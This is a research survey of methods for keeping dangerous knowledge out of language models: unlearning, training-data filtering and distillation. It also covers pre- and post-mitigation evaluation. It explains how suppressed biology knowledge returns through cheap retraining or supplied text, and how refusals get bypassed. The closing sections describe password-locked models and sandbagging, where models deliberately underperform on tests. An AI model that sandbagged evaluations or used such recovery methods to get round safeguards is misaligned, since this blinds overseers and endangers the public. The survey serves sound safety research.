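Yang and colleagues tested their unlearned models by training them again on the forgotten items themselves. On the Harry Potter books, the original model scored 58.3 for factual knowledge, measured by how closely its answers matched the correct wording. Unlearning reduced this to 0. Retraining raised it to 15.7, compared with 30.1 to 46.1 for five other methods, so the forgotten material returned more slowly. But retraining can also teach a model the material afresh. Without a comparison model that had never learned the material, the test can't show how much of the score came from recovered knowledge. The refusals may also have kept the score down, since Yang and colleagues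 partly credit them for the method's robustness.

They ran this test only on the Harry Potter books and TOFU, both of which the model had learned by fine-tuning. The test therefore provides little evidence about the pretraining knowledge that Deeb and Roger found so hard to remove.

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, first show that some methods fail even without retraining. They chose 25 facts about the Challenger space shuttle disaster and asked about each in several ways. For example, they might ask directly how many seconds after lift-off the shuttle broke apart, or ask in reverse which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds. They counted a fact as forgotten only if no wording revealed it. After RMU, a small Llama model revealed 8% of the facts when asked directly but 96% when asked in reverse. RMU also reacted to the word "Challenger" only when it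 had a capital letter, which suggests that it had tied the forgetting to the name more than to the event.

The paper's own method, JensUn++, trains a model to answer questions about the chosen facts with a polite statement that it cannot verify the information, and to switch to that statement even partway through a correct answer. It trains the model to match the original on everything else. After unlearning four topics in turn, the Llama model revealed an average of 3% of the facts, down from 95%, and produced no gibberish.

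Peleg and colleagues then retrained the models on material from the retain set, and the fewest forgotten facts returned in models treated with JensUn++. This is a good test of whether ordinary later training would undo the method by accident, but it is less demanding than retraining on T, which directly trains a model to give the kind of answers it had learned to withhold. JensUn++ is also, by design, a form of refusal training. The evidence shows that it suppresses facts thoroughly and across many wordings, but does not establish whether it removes them.

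### What else the model loses

A model's harmless knowledge overlaps with its dangerous knowledge, and unlearning can damage both. Standard tests may miss the loss of harmless knowledge, because few of their questions cover the affected area. Ko and colleagues therefore looked more closely at these gaps, which they call knowledge holes.

They took keywords from the texts Li and colleagues had used to unlearn biology, and had a language model write harmless questions around them. After they discarded questions that were invalid or answerable from those texts, 105 were left. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 7.8, and none of its answers got a 1. After RMU, the average was 4.5, and 45.7% of the answers got a 1, which usually meant they were incomplete or meaningless. For example, the model could no longer coherently answer a question about how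 virology relates to medicine and other sciences. RMU lowered the model's MMLU score only from 58.5% to 57.4%.

The damage varied with the method. On a different set of harmful texts, a version of gradient ascent led to the lowest grade on 75.2% of nearby harmless questions, compared with 31.7% for the least damaging method tested. Ko and colleagues also report that RMU led to the lowest grade on 98.7% of questions about wider subjects. They found those questions by training another model to search for failures and keeping the ones with the worst answers, so the figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary users would get such poor answers.

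Peleg and colleagues found similar damage in their shuttle experiment. When they asked which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger", the original model correctly answered L. After RMU, it repeated "Answer" over and over, and most other methods also failed. This was partly because "Challenger" had appeared in the training material only in connection with facts to forget. When they added harmless questions that used the same words or concerned closely related subjects, most methods preserved more of the knowledge to be kept. With gradient difference, for example, accuracy on that knowledge rose from 23.8% to 45.2%, compared with 51.1% in the original model.

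Repairing a model after unlearning is riskier. Ko and colleagues took a model that had stopped giving harmful answers and retrained it on harmless questions it had failed. It answered those questions better, but the share of harmful replies rose from zero to 10% with one form of retraining and to 90% with another. Since the retraining questions were harmless, the harmful knowledge had probably stayed in the weights. When the team instead added the failed questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning, harmful replies stayed at zero but new gaps appeared elsewhere.

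### What unlearning can and cannot promise

Unlearning can make a model perform no better than random guessing on a chosen subject, and the best recent methods still work when users reword their questions. This is a useful extra barrier for a closed model, whose developer controls any further training. The developer still has to check the model's performance on related subjects, because unlearning may hinder a virology student more than a determined attacker.

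Nobody has shown that unlearning completely removes knowledge that a large language model gained in pretraining. Even a model that passed Deeb and Roger's test might only have hidden the knowledge better. Among the newer methods, block re-insertion has the best evidence because it was tested the right way, but its own developers did the testing and some of the knowledge returned. Stronger evidence would come from an independent team free to choose its own ways of recovering the knowledge.

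Until then, the developer of an open-weight model should assume that someone with the weights can recover much of what unlearning suppressed. The developer could go further by training a fresh network on the unlearned model's answers or by keeping the dangerous material out of pretraining.

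## Leaving knowledge out of training, and how it can return

Data filtering avoids the main problem with unlearning, because a model that was never trained on a subject has no knowledge of it to remove. But someone has to find the relevant documents among hundreds of millions, and the model may learn the subject from the ones they miss. Even if the filter works perfectly, a user can supply the missing knowledge later.

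### Filtering half a trillion tokens

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues, a team mostly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested whether filtering training data could prevent a model from learning the biology that the WMDP questions cover. Their filter first checked each document for keywords, such as "pathogen", that a language model had extracted from 24,453 biology documents. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. For the rest, a classifier estimated whether each document contained the unwanted knowledge or merely used related words. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, because keyword searches need little computation and the classifier only had to check the remaining documents.

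The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens came from a separate collection with more instructional and specialised text. The "strong" filter removed every document that the keywords had flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main collection and 9.36% in the final one. The "weak" filter did the same to the main collection but used the classifier on the final one, where it removed only 4.96%. The classifier thus kept nearly half of the flagged documents in that collection, which suggests that filtering by keywords alone removes a lot of harmless science.

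On tests of general knowledge, the filtered models did about as well as a model trained on all the data, but they did much worse on the biology questions. The team used the stricter set of 868 multiple-choice questions and a second format with 1,076 questions, which showed the model each possible answer separately and measured how probable the model found it, so the model couldn't guess by comparing answers. The filtered models did no better than chance in this second format.

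O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the models on the biology documents for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this retraining far longer than models treated with circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity on a chosen subject. Other researchers have typically undone safeguards of that kind within a few hundred steps.

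A second relearning test used Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. The filtered models' biology scores stayed the same, apparently because these models had no hidden knowledge to recover. Circuit breaking soon stopped working. Since the articles didn't teach biology, the knowledge that came back must have been in the model all along, as when maths problems revived an RMU model's biology scores.

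Filtering looked weaker on the multiple-choice questions. Circuit breaking lowered those scores further, and the filtered models' scores rose surprisingly far when the researchers manipulated the models' internal activity directly. The manipulation failed in the format where the models couldn't compare answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions rather than knowledge of biology. If so, filtering's apparent weakness here is mostly a fault in the test. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted the manipulation better.

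The team also tried to strengthen the filter by adding documents containing false biology to the training data. This didn't clearly help, and retraining the filtered models on these documents often raised their scores. The documents may have made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

Those 10,000 steps use only about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, and O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone able to retrain a model for 100 steps could probably continue for thousands more. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing for one such run would cost less than $100, provided that a suitable collection of texts already exists. Obtaining the texts may be the greater obstacle, since the WMDP questions and texts cost over $200,000 to produce,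 and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

### Two students with the same answers

Filtering requires training a new model from scratch. It would be cheaper to make an existing model behave exactly like one that never learned the subject. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether that would be enough to remove the knowledge. They used distillation, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to each possible next token.

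In one experiment, English represented the knowledge to keep and Korean the knowledge to remove. Two student models, identical in design, were trained to match a teacher model on English and Korean text. The teacher had 100 million weights and had trained only on English. One student started with the weights of a model trained equally on both languages, and the other started with random weights. Matching the teacher made the first student as bad at Korean as a model that had never trained on it.

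The researchers measured the mismatch between teacher and student with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p log(p / q)

Here p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and the sum covers all tokens. Suppose that a teacher without any knowledge of the WHO's founding year gives 1948 and 1949 a probability of 50% each, while the student still gives 1948 a probability of 90% and 1949 only 10%. The divergence is

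0.5 ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5 / 0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51

It reaches zero only when the student also gives each year 50%.

In the experiment, the divergence fell almost to zero for both students. The researchers then retrained both students and the teacher on Korean for 500 steps, at several settings. The student that had started from the old weights learned Korean quickly, while the one that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the teacher. The same happened in a second experiment, in which the models kept addition and subtraction while the researchers tried to remove multiplication and division.

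This is the cleanest evidence that models with nearly the same outputs can differ in what they know. In an ordinary unlearning experiment, the treated model and the model it is compared with may still answer differently, and that difference might explain why one relearns faster. Here the students had the same design, teacher and retraining, and gave nearly the same probabilities even on Korean text. Only their starting weights differed. Something useful for Korean must therefore have survived in the old weights, and even a tester who could read every probability the students produced would have seen almost no sign of it.

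The experiment doesn't show what survived, which might have been Korean vocabulary and grammar or only a general readiness to process Korean text. The models were also tiny, and a language isn't a single fact of the kind covered by Deeb and Roger's definition of removal. But the result is a serious problem for any unlearning method whose success is judged by outputs. The best result such a method can achieve is a model that behaves exactly like one that never learned the subject, and in this experiment that still left some of what the model had learned.

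Lee and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning methods to a model, then distilled it into a network with random weights. The new model resisted relearning much better than the unlearned one, and in some cases almost as well as a model trained on filtered data. It learned only from the unlearned model's outputs, so it mostly did not acquire knowledge that those outputs no longer showed. Its resistance depends on how well the initial unlearning works. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the model with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, which it was meant to retain, compared with 80% for another method. The distilled version of the RMU model also resisted relearning less well.

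Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one. They replaced its weights θ with

(1 − α)θ + αβN

where N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise, and α sets how much damage to do. With α at 0.6, for example, each weight keeps 40% of its old value and gains a little noise. The damaged model then learns again from the outputs of the undamaged one. At the strongest setting, this resisted relearning as well as perfect data filtering did, for 60–80% of the computing power, and the researchers had to label only 0.01% of the training data. That would still be a very large bill for a leading developer. But companies often distil large models into smaller ones anyway to save money, and they could apply unlearning first.

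### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even if only one sentence on it matters. Models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early language model, was trained on English documents that contained occasional French phrases, and its developers found that it had learned some basic French.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents. To hide the WHO's founding year, a document filter would have to discard an entire article on the WHO, while a token filter could blank out only "1948". They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and tried to remove it while preserving biology. A small classifier labelled each token from its context, because "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. In one version, the medical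 tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model wasn't trained to predict them. In a more thorough version, a placeholder replaced them.

For the largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, the thorough version left a model as poor at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Document filtering had the same effect as cutting the computing power to about 1/30. Filtered models of both kinds scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Models trained with token filtering often answered open-ended questions with nonsense, such as the claim that bone cysts are a kind of bacteria. Their knowledge of biology declined slightly, and that of more distant subjects hardly changed.

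Token filtering also held up better in a relearning test. To catch up with an unfiltered model, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as much medical text as a model treated with RMU, and 1.5 times as much as a document-filtered model.

### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with unlearning during pretraining. They also used medicine as the stand-in, and trained models with up to about one billion weights. They used a classifier to rank documents by medical content and removed the highest-ranked ones, which made up 20% of all tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting medical text.

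They then retrained each finished model on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research, until it matched an unfiltered model of the same size at predicting other PubMed text. The table shows how many tokens this took, in millions.

| Number of weights | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | Filtering with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
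| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression during pretraining meant that restoring the knowledge took about 20 times as much retraining, while adding RMU afterwards raised the amount only about 1.5 times. The advantage of suppression also grew with model size. However, the 2.09 million tokens of retraining equalled only about 0.01% of that model's pretraining data, and retraining eventually overcame every method. On medical questions, as opposed to medical text, the suppressed and token-filtered models performed about equally by the end of retraining. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

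Suppressing knowledge during pretraining also doesn't strictly remove it. Gradient ascent still lets some of the deleted documents influence the weights, and making an answer conspicuously unlikely can leave a trace of it there. A model trained this way could be harder to retrain than one whose data was only filtered, yet still hold more information about the subject.

### Why filtering looks strong in one study and weak in another

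O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted retraining on about 305 million tokens. Glarou and Jaggi's largest document-filtered model caught up after 100,000 tokens, about one three-thousandth as many. The studies measured different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

O'Brien and colleagues asked specific questions, whereas Glarou and Jaggi averaged the prediction penalty over every token in a medical text, including many that have little to do with medical facts. A model can lower that average by learning the layout, tone and stock phrases that research papers share, which it can pick up from a small sample. The filtered model also had an easier target than it seems, because it was further trained on PubMed and the unfiltered model it had to match was not.

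Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of the tokens in a medical paper are routine and 10% depend on medical facts.

| | Penalty on routine tokens | Penalty on factual tokens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 2.0 | 6.0 | 2.40 |
| Filtered model | 2.1 | 7.0 | 2.59 |
| Filtered model after learning only the style | 1.8 | 7.0 | 2.32 |

The filtered model ends up with a lower average penalty than the unfiltered one without having learned any medical facts. The 100,000 tokens may therefore measure how much training the model needs to write like a medical journal. Questions have the opposite weakness, because a model could regain a lot of background knowledge and still pick the wrong answers, which would make the filter look more durable than it is.

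The studies also differed in subject and scale. WMDP covers a narrow area of biology that depends on specialist papers. Medicine is a broad subject that overlaps with biology and everyday health advice, so a filtered model is likely to have learned much of the surrounding material already. The models of O'Brien and colleagues had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, while the largest in *DETER* had about one billion weights and trained on roughly 20 billion tokens. An unfiltered model of that size learns less medicine, so a filtered one has less to learn to match it.

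It is unclear how much model size matters by itself. In *DETER*, plain filtering was about as hard to undo in larger models as in smaller ones. Maiwald and colleagues found that it became much harder to undo with size in protein language models, which learn to predict missing parts of proteins instead of words. They trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights on data that left out viral proteins. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins, but their predictions for other proteins hardly changed. Retraining on the withheld proteins restored nearly all the lost performance. This took almost no computing power for the smallest models and less than $80 worth of computing power for the largest. Larger models learned faster from each example, but they had also fallen further behind their unfiltered counterparts.

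Filtering training data has made language and protein models markedly worse at a chosen subject, and retraining them on the missing material brings performance back. We would expect this if the models really lacked the knowledge, since people who don't know a subject can also learn it. How difficult recovery is depends on how much a model has to learn and who can obtain the data. Most viral protein data is already public, so developers of protein models can't rely on it being hard to obtain.

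### What developers disclose about their own filtering

Leading companies have published much less about filtering their own training data. Several mentioned it in 2025, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none said precisely what or how much they had filtered, how they had done it, or how they had checked the result. Rathi and Radford wrote early in 2026 that most leading developers use basic data filtering for safety.

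The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives an example of "basic" filtering. Beam's developers removed duplicate passages, which a model might otherwise memorise, along with sensitive personal information and "not safe for work" content. They left filtering for specific harms to the future. A developer can therefore truthfully claim to filter its data for safety even if its model was trained on everything available about dangerous viruses.

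Developers of biological models tend to be more specific about what they leave out, as Maiwald and colleagues describe. Evo 2, a model of genomes, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. These categories are easier to define than "text that would help someone make a weapon". An outsider can also understand what the model should be unable to do and test whether it is.

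### Knowledge that arrives with the question

A model can use a fact it never learned in training if the user includes it in the request. O'Brien and colleagues tested how well filtered models could use such help. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. The questions were meant to be hard for non-experts but trivial for anyone who had just read the abstract. The models answered each question once without the abstract and once with it. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well when given the abstract.

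Circuit breaking was more useful here, because it interferes with how a model processes the subject, even when the text it is given contains the answer. Filtering and circuit breaking therefore complement each other. But no defence, alone or combined with others, held when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the abstracts.

The test shows that a filtered model can use dangerous text, but not that it can replace an expert, because finding an answer in a short paragraph is much easier than combining dozens of papers into a working plan. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that if a search tool can find the right passage, a person could use the same tool and read it without the model. That is reassuring if the person needs only one fact, but less so if they need a model to collect many sources, explain them and identify what is missing.

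In *UnUnlearning* (2024), Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues had already named this problem "ununlearning" and argued that it limits what any form of removal can achieve. Even exact unlearning, which leaves a model as if it had never trained on certain data, controls only what the model learns in training. Developers who want to keep a model away from a subject therefore still need to filter content while people use it. This filtering has the same limits as any output filter, especially for open-weight models.

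### Facts that a model works out from hints

Filtering can also fail because the remaining documents imply what the removed ones stated, as with the news item about the WHO's 75th anniversary. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether a language model can combine many such hints during training.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about the distances and directions between real cities and places with names such as "City 50337". They used only real cities at least 2,000 kilometres from these places, so that a nearby city would not reveal the answer, and added small errors to the distances. None of the statements identified City 50337 as Paris. When the researchers then asked which country the city was in or what people commonly ate there, the model gave the right answer clearly more often than a baseline that allowed for lucky guesses.

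In other experiments, models inferred how strongly a coin was biased from the results of single tosses, and worked out a mathematical formula from pairs of inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted. When researchers put up to 200 of the training examples directly into a request and didn't let GPT-3.5 reason in writing, it did worse than it had after training. The model had evidently put the hints together during training, which leaves no written steps to check.

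The method was unreliable, and the models failed to learn some of the formulas at all. The conditions were also favourable. Each unnamed city had about 5,000 examples, whereas hints about a dangerous procedure would be spread thinly across billions of sentences. GPT-3.5 had also already learned a great deal about Paris and only had to connect a new label to it. To work out an unpublished laboratory method, the model would have to produce knowledge it did not have in any form.

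More recent evidence from protein models suggests that a model can make up for some missing data but not all. When Maiwald and colleagues left out only certain families of viruses, performance fell mainly on those families, so the models had not filled the gaps using related families. They also took a model trained without viral proteins and trained it further to predict the effects of mutations, using laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. Its predictions for viral proteins improved too, enough to close 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed well ahead.

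General skill can thus replace some of the missing knowledge without restoring the specifics. But protein models cannot reason in words, so these results may understate how much a current chatbot could infer. A developer who wants to claim that filtering worked should test the model's abilities in the subject rather than rely on the list of deleted documents.

### What a filtered model can no longer do

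A model that knows nothing about dangerous viruses can't help a vaccine researcher with them either. The loss also spreads to related subjects. In the largest models in *DETER*, the penalty on correct answers to questions about medicine, the intended target, rose by 1.27 with filtering alone and by 4.09 with suppression. It also rose by 0.44 and 0.59 on biology, but by only 0.03 and 0.16 on other general subjects. Better classifiers could reduce the damage, but they cannot separate knowledge that serves both attack and defence.

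Another worry is that a model has to know something about a danger to recognise it. This seems to hold for abusive language. Several studies have found that models trained on less toxic text are worse at identifying toxic text, and sometimes easier to provoke into writing it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can show without specialist knowledge. If so, filtering would do little about the stereotypes that survive safety tuning.

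Rathi and Radford found that filtering precise knowledge out of training did little to stop a model from recognising the subject. A simple detector attached to a filtered model could tell medical words from other words almost as well as one attached to an unfiltered model. They then trained models to refuse health questions and answer all others. The models trained with the thorough version of token filtering refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. Document filtering worked badly, because the model refused ordinary questions nearly as often as health questions.

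Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered models had learned to separate familiar material from unfamiliar. This would let a model refuse a whole subject but not make distinctions within it, and the filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. Similarly, a model with no knowledge of virology might be able to refuse every question about viruses but unable to tell a worried parent's question from a weapon maker's. This weakness matters more when users supply the missing text themselves, because the model might follow a dangerous procedure without recognising the danger.

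The developer of a closed model can recover some of the lost benefits. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting a filtered model to a database of sensitive knowledge only when it is serving trusted users. The model's ability to use a supplied passage is a weakness when its weights are open, but an advantage here. Maiwald and colleagues describe training that confines the sensitive knowledge to a small part of the network, which the developer can cut out of the version it releases while keeping a complete version for vetted users. With either approach, the developer would have to protect the database or the complete model as carefully as an unfiltered model.

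## Measuring what a model can do without its safeguards

A model's score on a dangerous task depends both on what it can do and on whether it complies. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports results for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on a set of written questions about biological threats. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, so its score did not show how much biology it knew. OpenAI then trained a copy to comply and to do better at biology, and the copy outscored human experts, who scored about 20%.

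Testing a model with its safeguards in place is called post-mitigation evaluation, and testing it without them is called pre-mitigation evaluation.

### Why one test is not enough

Suppose a capable model gets 80% of dangerous questions right when it answers them, and an incapable model gets 5%. Strong safeguards let 5% of the questions through, and weak ones let 80% through. If the safeguards are equally likely to block easy and hard questions, a model's post-mitigation score is the percentage it gets right when it answers multiplied by the percentage of questions let through.

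| | Strong safeguards | Weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Capable model | 80% before, 4% after | 80% before, 64% after |
| Incapable model | 5% before, 0.25% after | 5% before, 4% after |

Someone who sees only post-mitigation scores cannot tell the capable model with strong safeguards from the incapable model with weak ones, because both score 4%. The incapable model with strong safeguards is also hard to distinguish from these two, because its score differs by only about four correct answers on a 100-question test. Only the capable model with weak safeguards has a clearly different score. Someone who sees only pre-mitigation scores can tell which models are capable, but not whether their safeguards work. A published refusal rate measures the safeguards but not the model's underlying ability.

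Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers need to test models both with and without safeguards, because the right decision depends on both the model's capability and the strength of its safeguards. A capable model with strong safeguards may be safe to offer online, but its developer has to protect the weights and be careful about letting customers fine-tune it. An incapable model with weak safeguards may be safe to release even with open weights, though its developer should improve the safeguards before building a more capable successor. A capable model with weak safeguards isn't ready for release in any form.

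Bowen and colleagues argue that evaluations should help developers plan as well as show whether a model is safe. They are replying to the objection that a developer needs only one good argument for safety, either that the model can't do anything dangerous or that it reliably refuses. Their reply is persuasive, because the next model may have dangerous abilities, and the argument from refusals fails as soon as someone gets past them.

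### A case study of four models

Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI tried their approach on four models from 2024. They had no versions from before safeguards were added, so they used the roughly 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions from WMDP, which the models almost never refused. The scores therefore give a minimum for what the models knew.

To test the safeguards, they used GPT-4o to rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, closer to what someone building a chemical weapon might ask. A classifier flagged 39 of these as unsafe, and an automated judge assessed whether each model complied with those.

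| Model | Correct on multiple-choice questions | Complied with unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

On multiple-choice scores alone, o1 and GPT-4o would have looked equally risky. In a later summary, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) applied thresholds of 60% for accuracy and 20% for compliance. By those thresholds, o1 is capable with strong safeguards, GPT-4o is capable with weak ones, and the other two models are less capable with strong safeguards. With an accuracy threshold of 80%, none of the four would count as dangerously capable, but GPT-4o's safeguards would still look weak.

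Bowen and colleagues stress that the thresholds are arbitrary, and the sample of unsafe requests is small. If a model complied with 5 out of 39, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 27%, which could put it above or below the 20% threshold. The gap between GPT-4o and the others is too large to be due to chance. Multiple-choice chemistry questions also measure only roughly how well a model could guide someone through making a weapon. However, an experiment with open-weight Llama 3 models gives the method some support. When Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned these models to be helpful-only, refusals fell sharply but the multiple-choice scores barely changed.

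### What companies published in 2025 and 2026

Bowen and colleagues also reviewed the safety reports of leading companies. They found that companies rarely tested models both with and without safeguards, used inconsistent methods and terms, and often described the results too vaguely to be useful.

OpenAI did best, publishing detailed results for o1 both before and after mitigations. Google reported only post-mitigation results for Gemini 1.5, and wrote that refusals had become more frequent without giving a rate. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of its models but didn't say how often they refused, and published no post-mitigation results. Meta tested some models "without guardrails", but they still refused. It publicly described its chemical, biological and nuclear testing of Llama 3.1 in a single sentence, without making clear which version it had tested.

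By 2026, Anthropic had begun to report results both with and without safeguards in several areas. It gave results for the helpful-only and fully trained versions of Claude Opus 5 on influence campaigns, and tested Opus 4.8's cybersecurity skills with and without safeguards. In its June report on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical or biological weapons. It concluded that the model fell short of Anthropic's threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic assessed the classifiers around Fable 5 separately in the same report.

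OpenAI likewise put capability tests and safeguard tests in separate parts of its April 2026 report on GPT-5.5. OpenAI defines its Critical threshold for cybersecurity by ability alone, so trained refusals can't keep a model below it. A model crosses the threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI tests refusals separately. For GPT-6 Astra, it reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds and used automated attackers to search for new ones.

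The first gap has therefore narrowed at these two companies, mostly because of changes at Anthropic, although Anthropic still publishes no separate cybersecurity scores for Fable 5.1. Terms remain inconsistent. For example, Anthropic's use of "no safeguards" has shifted.

### Estimating raw ability

A pre-mitigation test needs a model without safeguards, but such a model may never have existed. Bowen and colleagues point out that developers may train a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time. In that case, no earlier version was fully helpful but not yet trained to refuse, so the developer has to build a helpful-only model for testing.

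The resulting model is similar to the released one but has different weights, so its abilities may differ too. Bowen and colleagues suggest checking that it does at least as well as the released model on subjects where neither refuses. OpenAI made a similar check on gpt-oss. After further training, the model refused almost no unsafe requests, and its score on a difficult general science test held up. Anthropic tested the release candidate for Claude Opus 4.6, along with safety-trained versions and several helpful-only versions from different points in training. Building a helpful-only model also creates a risk that someone could steal it.

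Switching off the output filters is simpler, but it leaves trained refusals in place, as the results for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. The method is more informative for tasks that a model doesn't refuse. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra with its cyber filters off and, according to the trade news site Forkast, found that the model could carry out simulated software supply-chain attacks.

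Once a model complies, evaluators still have to get its best work out of it, which is called elicitation. The wording of a request can greatly affect the quality of the answer. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Asking a model to translate like a professional is a fair test of its French, but a prompt that includes a French–English dictionary helps too much because it supplies part of the ability being tested.

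Tools and repeated attempts can also raise scores. In OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues found that web browsing improved the biology results but did little for cybersecurity, where the fine-tuned model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. That many attempts might be practical for someone working offline on copied software, but an attacker would be easier to notice on a live system.

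### OpenAI's worst-case test

The most demanding approach is to fine-tune a model on the dangerous task itself. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, because it could not recall the weights afterwards. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions: whether attackers could train the model to reach OpenAI's High level of ability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether its release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

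Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing power but could not build a model comparable to gpt-oss from scratch. They trained copies of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared them with OpenAI's closed model o3 and several open-weight models.

The copies did worse overall than o3, which was below the High level. In biology, they did about as well as the best rival open-weight models or slightly better. Tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, gave similar results. The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity, partly because the original model had never refused those tests. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the model had not reached High in either area, and the company released it.

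The comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to existing risks, since OpenAI didn't give the competing models the same extra training. The estimate of the model's absolute ability could be too low, because the training sets were small and the tools simple. Wallace and colleagues also suggest that further pretraining on documents the company had filtered out might raise the scores. They warn that a series of releases could become dangerous together, even if each looks like a small step. The test covers only methods available in 2025, but the weights remain public as methods improve.

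### Models that hide a known ability

If fine-tuning fails to reveal an ability, the model may lack it or the fine-tuning may be too weak. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues devised a way to test the method. They trained strong models to answer well if a request contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They could then measure the hidden ability with the password and see how much of it further fine-tuning recovered without the password.

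On tasks with long answers, such as programming and maths, a single good example often recovered most of the ability, while multiple-choice questions took several hundred examples. Training on examples from one locked subject could also restore performance in others, even those locked with different passwords, but training on subjects that had never been locked had little effect.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried rewarding correct answers without showing the model any examples. This often worked, but it needs a model that sometimes gets the answer right. A model trained to imitate a very poor mathematician almost never did, so there were few correct answers to reward. This is a concern if a model's hidden skills exceed its testers' skills, because the testers could not write good examples to train it on instead.

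These locks may have been unusually easy to undo because the researchers had added them through fine-tuning. In an experiment with very small models, locks learned from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to undo, but the hidden ability still eventually returned.

Researchers call it "sandbagging" when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run by the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on certain tests unless given a password. The others performed normally but had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. A second team had to identify which models were sandbagging.

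That team classified only one of the five models correctly without retraining them, and two with retraining. A single correct example from the relevant test restored full performance in every sandbagging model, but the scores of normal models sometimes rose too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Training the models to stop refusing was ineffective, so a helpful-only model could comply with every request and still perform below its ability.

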